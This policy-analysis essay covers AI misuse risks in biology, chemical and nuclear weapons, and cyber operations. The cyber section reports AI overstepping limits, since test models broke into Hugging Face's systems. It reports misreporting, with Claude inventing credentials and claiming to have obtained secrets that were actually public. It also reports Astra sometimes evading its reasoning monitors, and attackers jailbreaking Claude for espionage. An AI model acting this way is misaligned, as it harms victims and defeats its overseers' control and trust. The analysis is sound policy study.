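The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing biological weapons but allows work on the same organisms for protective or other peaceful purposes. The same experiment can therefore be legal or illegal depending on its purpose, which a scientist's questions to a chatbot may not reveal. Several countries tried to develop botulinum toxin as a weapon, for example, and doctors now use tiny amounts of it to treat migraine.

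Anthropic argues that people who are openly malicious are usually amateurs. A skilled actor can make each request look like ordinary medical research, so that only the context gives cause for concern. Anthropic cites the historical example of Biopreparat, the Soviet organisation that ran a vast weapons programme. Most of its researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science, because their superiors had not told them otherwise.

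The difficulty with this argument is that a hidden programme and an innocent one may look alike. Suppose that 1,000 research groups do dual-use work, ten of them secretly belong to weapons programmes, and a warning sign appears in eight of those ten and in 99 (one in ten) of the 990 innocent groups. Only eight of the 107 groups with the sign, or about 7%, then belong to weapons programmes. If a second, unrelated sign is equally informative, the share among groups that show both rises to about 39%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Anthropic looks at accounts and institutions as well as individual requests, and why even two warning signs are not proof.

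Some of the signs in the five cases are weaker than they appear. The scientists hid their locations, but anyone using Claude from an unsupported country has to do that. Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Other signs are harder to dismiss. In one case, work presented as civilian was to be done at a military research institute. In another, a scientist asked Claude to keep descriptions of the agents vague in progress reports for a national programme.

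David Stiefel of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, takes a calmer view in *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*. He reads the cases as clear evidence that people try to misuse AI, but is encouraged that Anthropic detected and stopped them. On this view, the risks remain manageable if safeguards keep pace with the technology.

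Both halves of that reading go slightly beyond the evidence. "Attempted misuse" implies a bad purpose, which Anthropic does not assert. The company can also report only the cases it found, and one operator returned after a ban. Its filters blocked the most dangerous virus work on stronger models, which supports Stiefel. They did not stop most of the toxin research, because Anthropic had built them to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

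Stricter filters would also block medical research, as they did on Fable 5. Toxins yield painkillers and research tools, and virologists study how viruses change partly to recognise dangerous natural strains early. The scientists who object most strongly to new restrictions are concerned with government research rules more than chatbots, but their argument that restrictions would certainly block research to prevent a hypothetical weapon applies to both.

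The five cases justify closer checks on who is using the strongest models, but they do not show that any of the scientists was working on a weapon. A policy that treated every dual-use project as a weapons programme would be wrong far more often than right.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Screening began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to the laboratory synthesis of poliovirus in 2002, after which companies began to develop screening software. In the United States, screening is now a condition of federal funding for life sciences research. Under a policy the White House issued on 5 November 2026, recipients will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers.

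NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that suppliers must check orders with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), confirm who their customers are, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines may run only jobs that verified software has authorised, apart from limited offline use under approved conditions. An institution that violates the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from further funding for up to five years. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

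Several biosecurity experts welcomed the change with reservations, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks that the policy will make misuse harder but that some of its terms are vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins sees screening as only one of many necessary measures and would put more money into vaccines and hospitals.

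The policy's largest gap is that it does not bind companies, laboratories and individuals who spend private money. Some suppliers may screen every customer for convenience, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Large American DNA manufacturers support a law for the whole market because a company that screens can currently lose business to one that doesn't.

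The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also want such a law. In June 2026 they and several Nobel laureates signed FAI's open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI companies have an obvious interest in a safeguard that others must operate, but leaders of the DNA companies that would have to operate it also signed.

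Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would make screening a legal requirement. Neither has passed. NTI wants Congress to merge them, extend the requirements to every supplier, and have NIST test screening software against AI-designed sequences. It hopes this will become law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

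The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are moving in the same direction, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026). The European Commission has included screening in a biotechnology bill, according to ARI (2026), an American advocacy group. Hopkins expects that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers who want American customers would have to meet them. That pressure would be weaker on suppliers who serve only their home market, including any that a state weapons programme controls.

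### Oversight of risky research

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. This is work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven listed ways and could have serious consequences for society. The ban includes creating mirror organisms.

If a project might fall under the ban, its scientists and their institution must assess its risks and benefits. A single independent body then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. Until now, the agencies had reviewed such projects themselves. Scientists must also stop and report within 24 hours if their work unexpectedly meets the definition. If they don't, they can lose federal funding for up to five years.

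The White House's policy on high-risk life sciences research does not ban purely computational work, even when scientists use software to design new forms of biological agents, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The exception is research that involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern. The ordinary rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make what was designed. A group of officials from several agencies will monitor developments in AI and biology.

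It makes sense for the policy to cover laboratory work and not computer modelling, because drug research depends on computer models and a design alone can't infect anyone. But someone can send a design to a laboratory that the rules don't cover, and the policy gives officials no power over a design tool that is already public.

Many scientists dislike the policy for reasons unrelated to AI. In a statement quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology says the policy's broad categories will impede the country's ability to respond to outbreaks. The society's Allen Segal would rather spend money on safer facilities and training. Gronvall fears the policy will discourage all research into infectious disease.

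Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict, depending on how officials apply it. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), which covers the views of Lipsitch and Gronvall, reports that of 40 projects the government suspended in 2025, about half concerned tuberculosis, a slow-spreading, treatable disease. Tuberculosis research seems unlikely to cause the next pandemic, so the critics have reason to fear that a vague definition will restrict the wrong work.

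Agencies have 180 days from July, until mid-January 2027, to issue detailed guidance, although CIDRAP gives mid-November as the starting date. The 2025 suspension of possibly dangerous projects continues until the guidance and the new review body are in place. The ban does not cover privately funded research, but a working group is considering whether to extend the controls to it. The rules also do not apply to foreign scientists who receive no American money, so the rules would probably not have affected the five cases Anthropic found.

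### Controlled access to tools and data

Anthropic concludes from those cases that, because a filter cannot determine a scientist's purpose, the only safe way to offer advanced biological abilities is to vet users and keep enough records to notice misuse later. Users give up some privacy, and scientists in poorer or politically isolated countries may find it hard to qualify even if their work is harmless.

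Similar restrictions could apply to data. Some experts worry about training models on data that link a virus's genes to its behaviour, because a model can learn from such data what makes a pathogen dangerous. Restricting a small set of sensitive data would not affect most biological research and would also limit what open-weight tools can learn, but it has to happen before the data are public.

*Deterrence by Resilience*, a 2026 Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, treats biological data and biological AI tools as separate subjects for governance. American rules do not yet adequately cover either. Access programmes are company policy, and in September 2026 Bettelheim and Owens described federal involvement with AI developers as a system of voluntary consultations. Calls are growing for the government to review the most powerful models, perhaps through the Center for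 AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce. Such a review would cover large chatbots more easily than the many small design tools.

### Triggers agreed in advance

Raj Panjabi, formerly the White House's top biosecurity official, argues that governments should decide in advance which events will require action. In 2023, officials told him that bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president. Panjabi's team had already agreed that the decisive sign would be sustained spread between people. Hospital data showed no unusual rise in cases, so he advised waiting.

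Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, proposes similar triggers for AI. One is evidence that a person without advanced training used AI to solve experimental problems that once required an expert. Another is an order to a DNA supplier for a dangerous AI-generated sequence. The third is proof that AI has greatly reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. A chatbot's answer to a dangerous question is not a trigger, because Panjabi is looking for signs that AI is helping people get from a design to a working laboratory.

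Panjabi pairs these triggers with independent tests of models, tools for tracing AI-designed sequences, and wider screening of DNA orders. Most of these are better understood as preparations, because they would have to exist before anyone could notice that a trigger had occurred. A government would then face the harder decision of how to respond, such as whether to restrict a model that millions of people use. Triggers are also less useful against a secret state programme, which has strong reason to hide them.

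No American law contains such triggers. On 6 October 2026, President Trump and the leaders of several large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Superintelligence, a voluntary agreement that calls for internal monitoring, independent assessments and oversight by company boards. Panjabi objects that the accord largely lets companies decide when a risk is serious enough to act on.

### Attribution and the deterrence of states

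A government with a weapons programme can fund its own research and make its own DNA, so restrictions on grants and DNA orders are unlikely to stop it. The threat of exposure may restrain it more than it would a terrorist, because it has territory, trade and allies to lose. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues therefore treat attribution, or tracing an outbreak to its source, as a form of deterrence. The threat is credible only if investigators can distinguish a deliberate release from a natural outbreak or an accident with enough confidence to persuade other governments.

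AI companies could contribute a new kind of evidence from their chat records. Anthropic notes that scientists disclosed otherwise secret information about their work to Claude, and that companies can see activity that governments cannot. A warning at the research stage would be more valuable than an investigation after an attack. Companies may lose this visibility, since people who know they are being watched can switch to another provider or run an open-weight model themselves. Companies may also misread innocent research, and accusing a foreign laboratory on the basis of chat records is a serious matter.

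Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the UN Security Council in the autumn of 2026 to back a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids these weapons however they are made, so a new ban would add little to what is already prohibited. But the convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union expanded its weapons programme after joining.

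## Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons: why they rank below biology

In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses AI to look for new drugs, and their co-authors described an experiment that began as preparation for a conference talk on dual use. They set the company's molecule generator, a program that proposes new chemical structures, to look for toxic molecules. It proposed tens of thousands that it predicted to be highly poisonous, some of them related to known chemical weapons. This took under six hours, according to Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022).

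Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues published the result as a warning to their own field in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), an announcement from Lentzos's university, King's College London, calls the result a "wake-up call" for companies that use AI in drug discovery.

### A list of molecules is not a weapon

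The experiment showed that specialists could very quickly turn a tool for finding medicines into one that searches for poisons. The researchers did not make any of the molecules, so nobody knows how many are as toxic as predicted, or how many a chemist could make at all. To use one as a weapon, an attacker would still have to obtain ingredients, produce the substance in quantity and release it, all without getting caught.

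von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, dismissed the fear of AI-invented chemical weapons as unreasonable, since the world already has plenty of chemical warfare agents. This is a good objection where terrorists are concerned. A group that can't make a known agent gains little from a list of untested ones. A state might have more use for a new substance, because existing detectors and control lists might not cover it.

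Since 2022, the more important changes have been in the steps that come after such a list. A working group of 15 experts at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty against these weapons, studied AI throughout 2025, and its findings appear in the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AI tools now help chemists plan how to make a molecule, automated laboratories can run experiments for remote customers, and AI agents can coordinate several stages of design and testing. Together these could reduce the need for tacit, hands-on knowledge. Automated laboratories are still mostly found in advanced research, and the group is concerned about what such combinations could do in principle.

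### Why chemical weapons rank below biological ones

Companies tend to group chemical and biological weapons because know-how matters a great deal for both. Anthropic used to assess "CBRN" risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), but explains in its February risk report that it narrowed the category to chemical and biological weapons because knowledge can speed up their development much more. The main obstacle to radiological and nuclear weapons is access to materials. OpenAI has a single capability threshold for models that would help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat.

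Both companies nevertheless give priority to biology, because its worst case is much larger. Chemical weapons do not replicate as a contagious disease does, so the harm grows only in proportion to how much an attacker can make and deliver.

Anthropic adds that a chemical attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic total, which would give the authorities chances to step in. Suppose the police have a one-in-ten chance of discovering any single attack in advance. The chance that they discover none falls from 90% for one attack to about 12% for a series of 20 separately prepared attacks (0.9 to the twentieth power). These numbers are invented, and real attacks in a series would not be independent, but discovery becomes more likely as a plot grows.

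This reasoning applies to small groups. A state can manufacture chemical weapons in bulk and drop them from aircraft, as Iraq did in 1988 when it killed thousands of people in the town of Halabja.

### What Aum Shinrikyo achieved

The cult Aum Shinrikyo apparently turned to chemical weapons because its biological ones did not work, and it had more success with them. According to teaching material from the University of Pittsburgh, it had 20,000 to 40,000 members at its peak and assets of about $1.5 billion. It was good at recruiting scientists and engineers, although most were young and inexperienced. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* (Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith, 2016) also describes the cult's failed attempt to develop nuclear weapons.

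In 1994, the cult released a nerve agent in a neighbourhood of Matsumoto, killing seven people, according to Olson's *Aum Shinrikyo* (1999). On 20 March 1995, it attacked the Tokyo underground, affecting 15 stations. Thirteen people eventually died, according to *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, by the weapons researcher Jean Pascal Zanders. Zanders puts the number of injured at more than 5,500, while Olson puts it at just under 3,800.

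Aum Shinrikyo, a rich organisation with its own scientists, killed 20 people in its two best-known chemical attacks. This supports the lower ranking, but it is only one case, and NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* attributes the failure of the group's biological programme to bungling as much as to the difficulty of the work. A more competent group might have done more harm with chemical or biological weapons.

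CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary whose team interviewed members of the cult, considered chemical weapons more accessible to terrorists than biological ones. He said that growing bacteria takes a feel for the work, whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe. A chemical attack may therefore be more likely than a biological one, even though its worst case is smaller. If it were 20 times as likely but killed a thousandth as many people, its expected death toll would be a fiftieth as large.

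An attack four times as deadly as the one in Tokyo would count as catastrophic under OpenAI's compliance framework, but would probably fall short of the much higher threshold in its *Preparedness Framework*.

It is also unclear how much AI would add to the risk. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Sarin shortcut* (2025) warns that AI makes chemical weapons easier to make, but it says there are no publicly documented amateur attempts to make nerve agents because the ingredients are strictly controlled, not because amateurs lack chemical knowledge. If that is right, a chatbot that supplies only knowledge leaves the main obstacle in place, and controls on ingredients matter even more than the chatbot's filters.

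### OpenAI's reasons for treating nuclear weapons differently

OpenAI gives several reasons for concentrating its safeguards on areas other than nuclear weapons. Building a working one takes a great deal of expertise, and much of the information is classified. The builder also needs fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction), specialised equipment and a means of delivery. OpenAI adds that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting.

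The physical barriers are the most convincing of these reasons. Secrecy is a weaker one, because the original science is 80 years old. Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear*, which summarizes a magazine article, notes that North Korea built a bomb without a chatbot's help. But North Korea is a state with reactors and a large workforce. A small group with the same knowledge as North Korea's scientists would still have no fissile material.

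Unlike the other points, the one about classified study explains why OpenAI cannot measure the risk, not why the risk would be low. The company's framework lists nuclear weapons as a risk but doesn't mention them in any of the three capability levels for this category. OpenAI promises further research and talks with national security officials on how to assess the danger.

Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. They need no fissile material, so OpenAI's best argument is weaker here. But they would kill far fewer people than a nuclear bomb, and the main damage would probably be contamination and fear. An attacker still has to obtain a radioactive source, which is why Anthropic groups these weapons with nuclear ones.

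### A nuclear classifier made with the US government

A company without access to nuclear secrets cannot easily tell whether its model is revealing one. In April 2024, Anthropic therefore began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. For a year, NNSA staff tried to get dangerous information from successive Claude models in a secure environment.

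The agency then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It had prepared the list at a security classification level that Anthropic's staff were allowed to see. Anthropic's staff used the list to build a classifier, which the company announced on 21 August 2025, the same day Axios published *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

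Anthropic had to protect its users' data and the NNSA had to protect its secrets, so they could not simply test the classifier on real conversations. They used more than 300 invented prompts instead, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

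These three figures are consistent only if about 73% of the prompts were harmful. In a set of 300, that leaves about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations would still have about a 9% chance of making no mistakes on those 80. The test therefore cannot rule out a rate of 3,000 false alarms per 100,000 harmless conversations.

The classifier did raise false alarms once Anthropic began running it on a share of its real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some conversations that only discussed those events. A second tool that summarises several flagged conversations together correctly labelled them harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately suspicious prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. That is a better test than the invented prompts, though the testers may not have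 written as a careful spy would.

Anthropic planned to share the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Dividing the work between government and company is sensible, since the government knows what is dangerous and the company can see the conversations. But outsiders have to take much of it on trust, because the announcement reports how well the classifier works but not what the NNSA learned about how much Claude could help a weapons programme. The department is also a partner in Anthropic's wider scientific work, described in *Genesis Mission partnership*, so it is not an entirely independent examiner.

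### Could AI help states more than lone attackers?

If a lack of materials stops small groups, the greater danger may be that AI helps governments that can produce or buy those materials. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that AI could make a secret nuclear programme easier to run and hide. It might replace some of the skilled people such a programme needs and help its managers plan the production of fissile material.

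Allison and Herzog describe a race between concealment and detection with a simple index:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

The relative advantage index (RAI) is P minus D, where P is a state's ability to evade detection at time t and D is the ability of inspectors and intelligence agencies to find a secret programme. Because most experts believe detection is ahead today, the paper sets P at 20 and D at 50, which gives an index of −30. If P rose to 60 while D stayed the same, the index would be +10 and a secret programme would be more likely to succeed. If a new detection method then raised D to 80, the index would fall to −20.

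The concern is that evasion could stay ahead for several years before detection catches up. Companies improve AI continuously for commercial reasons, whereas governments have usually improved detection after a crisis. The discovery of Iraq's hidden programme in 1991, for example, led to broader powers for international inspectors. AI also helps detection, for instance by searching satellite images and trade records. The index's starting values are judgements and it is meant to organise thinking, so it cannot predict when, or whether, evasion will get ahead.

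Montgomery is more sceptical in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, arguing that new technologies do not by themselves help or hinder the spread of nuclear weapons, because other states respond and the would-be users have limitations. Past programmes often struggled to adopt complicated equipment. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI is already in wide commercial use, so most states will have people who know how to use it. That answers the point about adoption, but a state that uses AI well still has to enrich uranium or produce plutonium, which takes large facilities or gives off detectable emissions.

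The case for concern is stronger for procurement and finance, where much of the work is paperwork. Arnold (2026), in *Algorithms of Evasion*, warns that states such as North Korea and Iran could use AI to mass-produce forged documents and launder cryptocurrency, overwhelming banks and officials who check transactions by hand or by fixed rules. RUSI's *Beware the Robots* cites an international assessment that found only 16% of the countries examined had effective measures against the financing of weapons programmes. A nuclear classifier would probably miss this activity, because a forged invoice need not mention a weapon.

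Export controls might fill some of the remaining gaps. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, controls on technical data could conceivably apply to AI algorithms, training data and finished models. "Catch-all" rules can also cover unlisted software destined for a weapons programme. But information in the public domain is generally exempt, so the controls would seem not to cover a model that anyone can download.

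*Mind the Gap* (2024) objects more broadly that a fixation on hypothetical CBRN weapons has drawn attention away from the military use of AI for surveillance and targeting. This is a fair criticism of priorities, but it does not make the weapons risks smaller.

### The chemical weapons treaty and material controls

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon. This covers a molecule invented by AI even if it is not on the treaty's lists. The convention has inspectors, unlike the treaty on biological weapons, but the lists determine much of what they check and what countries must declare.

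Inspectors and police have traditionally watched who buys chemicals and equipment. The OPCW's working group warns that tracking buyers may miss some of the activity once customers can order experiments from a remote laboratory without handling anything themselves. It suggests safeguards similar to the screening of DNA orders. Suppliers of chemical design tools would verify their users' identities, block attempts to design prohibited substances, and test their models for dangerous abilities before release. Remote laboratories would control access and keep records.

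The group made 16 recommendations, including that the OPCW keep a list of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, paying particular attention to those that give access without checks. It also recommended that the OPCW draw up warning signs of misuse, such as an interest in highly toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason, or anonymous access for sensitive requests. As in biology, these signs justify asking questions but don't prove guilt. The OPCW can raise awareness among software companies but does not regulate them, so the proposals rely on persuasion.

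Several recommendations concern the OPCW's own use of AI. It could digitise the declarations that countries submit, search them for inconsistencies and have experts review the results. It could also use AI to look for dangerous chemicals not yet on the lists, a protective version of the 2022 experiment. It would have to hire data scientists and software engineers to do this work. The group also wants countries with advanced AI to help those whose AI is less advanced.

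Controls on materials work wherever an attacker's knowledge comes from. For nuclear weapons, they include international inspections of civilian facilities and searches for undeclared ones. Allison and Herzog explain that this effort concentrates on fissile material because the final assembly of a bomb can take place in a small laboratory, where it is hard to observe. If AI makes bomb design easier, these inspections and their funding become more important. For chemical weapons, however, the US government has halted funding for finding and destroying them, according to *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, October 2026).

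## Cyber operations: AI as a tool for attackers

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it had reached this view the night before, after a few days of tests. On 1 September it gave Astra the Critical rating, the first for any OpenAI model in any category. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra and limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

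Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* describes the delay as possibly the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. By contrast, Anthropic in February withdrew a promise to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them. It argued that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe if others continued without strong safeguards. OpenAI's delay lasted less than four weeks from the first announcement to the release, so it is weak evidence for or against that argument.

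### What the Critical rating means

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do what its developers wanted to prevent, and an exploit is a working method for using that flaw. A zero-day vulnerability is one unknown to the people who could fix it, so no update protects against it yet.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* classes a model as High if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit cyber operations. It could do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. A model is Critical if it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can take a general goal and devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish. OpenAI had released its first High model in this field only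 in February.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into exploits. Because those flaws may have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days during the test. Experts then tried Astra on a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system. It found unknown flaws in each and combined them into working attacks.

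Browsers and operating systems are among the best-defended software in wide use, so this is strong evidence that Astra has the skill the first condition requires. It is weaker evidence that Astra could do the same in "many" critical systems, and the announcement gives little evidence about the second condition. OpenAI was still right to act on this evidence, because the rating is meant to trigger safeguards before anyone has seen the harm.

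Before the release, OpenAI isolated its test environments, tightened protection of the model's weights and stopped internal work that didn't meet the new rules. It had also paused some training for two weeks after other OpenAI models broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face during a test. The next section covers this incident.

OpenAI also trained Astra to resist prompts written to defeat its safeguards. In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for Sol. But attackers can keep trying, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also looks for patterns across conversations and makes the model refuse more when an account seems risky. Those measures matter at least as much as the refusal rate.

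At release, Astra could still sometimes evade the systems that monitor its reasoning when testers told it to, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

### From a flaw to a whole operation

An attacker who learns of a flaw in widely used software still has to write code that exploits it, and then has to break into each target. AI can now do much of this work.

Finding new flaws and writing exploits used to require rare expertise. Running an operation takes more labour than expertise, because someone has to learn how the victim's network is arranged, sort through stolen files and decide where to go next. Anthropic considers AI's help with this labour the more pronounced risk, since it lets attackers work faster and against more targets with fewer people. Many organisations also leave known flaws unrepaired for months, so attackers often don't need to find new ones.

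### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group got around Claude's safeguards and tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases.

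The AI did 80–90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each operation. At peak activity, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second, a rate no human team could match.

Claude also made mistakes that a human spy would probably have avoided. It sometimes invented login details or claimed to have obtained secret information that was actually public. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Few of the 30 attempts succeeded, so the campaign is better evidence of how easily a state can now attempt such attacks than of how often they work. The models have also improved a great deal since then.

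### Spies, gangs and a lone activist

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, which also contains the biology cases, describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The table lists five of them.

| Attackers | Targets | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Mail from at least eight organisations, military drone technology, and over 300,000 identity records from a North African authority |
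| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Student data, citizens' home addresses, and more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month |
| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion gang | Many companies, among them an airline and an energy supplier | Over a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records |
| Russian-speaking extortionist | Travel and finance companies, then about 30 AI companies in four days | 26 gigabytes from one victim, and access keys for AI services |
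| French-speaking political activist | European parties, media and think tanks | About 140,000 records that included people's political opinions |

Some of these attackers moved quickly. One ShinyHunters affiliate turned a single stolen credential into full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another collected credentials for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The Russian group had agents check whether security products detected its malware, and rebuild any that was detected. Defenders have long relied on detection to force attackers to start again, but starting again now takes much less effort.

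Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The activist is its best example, because one person ran a campaign that until recently would have taken a skilled team. The evidence is weaker for the gangs. ShinyHunters was already stealing data on a large scale before it had help from AI, and nobody can observe what the same people would have done without it. Anthropic also chose the most notable cases and sees only the use of its own models.

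All of this harm was theft, spying or extortion. The closest any attack came to physical sabotage was at the energy company, where the intruders claimed they could control the current in customers' home car chargers. However, the attackers had only Anthropic's weaker models. No cyber operation in the report used Mythos or Fable, the company's strongest.

### What 832 banned accounts reveal

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these accounts, 67.3% had used AI to write malicious software, but only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move between machines inside a victim's network, which is harder because attackers have to react to what they find there.

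The researchers scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding up the user's apparent threat, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The 2025 espionage campaign scored 100.

The rise is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of it, and they could include only accounts whose activity Anthropic knew in enough detail. The score also measures how worrying a case looks, not whether the attack worked. Because it adds its parts rather than multiplying them, someone who wrote working malware but never used it can still score highly.

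*What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Security teams can therefore no longer treat a wide range of techniques as a sign of a well-funded group.

In the biology trials, AI helped novices far more on a computer than in the laboratory. That is a reason for caution in estimating how much it would help novice cyberattackers, but a cyberattack requires no laboratory work, and an AI agent can type the commands itself. The gap between knowing how to attack and doing it is therefore much narrower, and a novice's lack of practical skill protects the public less.

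### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Five months before Astra, Anthropic faced the same decision and was more restrictive. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model had found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, nearly all without human guidance, and that some were found in every major operating system and web browser. One was 27 years old and was in an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times. Developers have since fixed both.

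Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered up to $100 million in free use. It wanted to give them a head start because it expected other companies to have similar models before long. Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepted this reasoning in the blog post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

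Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress update from May, reports that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by then. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic and six outside firms checked 1,752 flaws that the model had reported in open-source software and rated as serious. They found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as serious as rated.

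In June, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It released a safer version of Mythos the same month, and by September Astra could also build attacks from unknown flaws. The partners therefore had exclusive use for a few months, long enough to find a great many flaws but not to repair most of them.

### From costly crime to catastrophe

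Cybercrime costs the world perhaps $500 billion a year, an estimate that Anthropic treats as rough. OpenAI defines severe harm as at least hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or thousands of people dead or gravely injured. To reach the financial threshold, one attack would have to do as much damage as a large part of a year's cybercrime.

No known cyberattack has come close to causing a catastrophe. NotPetya, malicious software that Russian military hackers released in Ukraine in 2017, spread to companies around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, according to the US government. Hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in 2015, but engineers restored it within hours by operating the equipment by hand.

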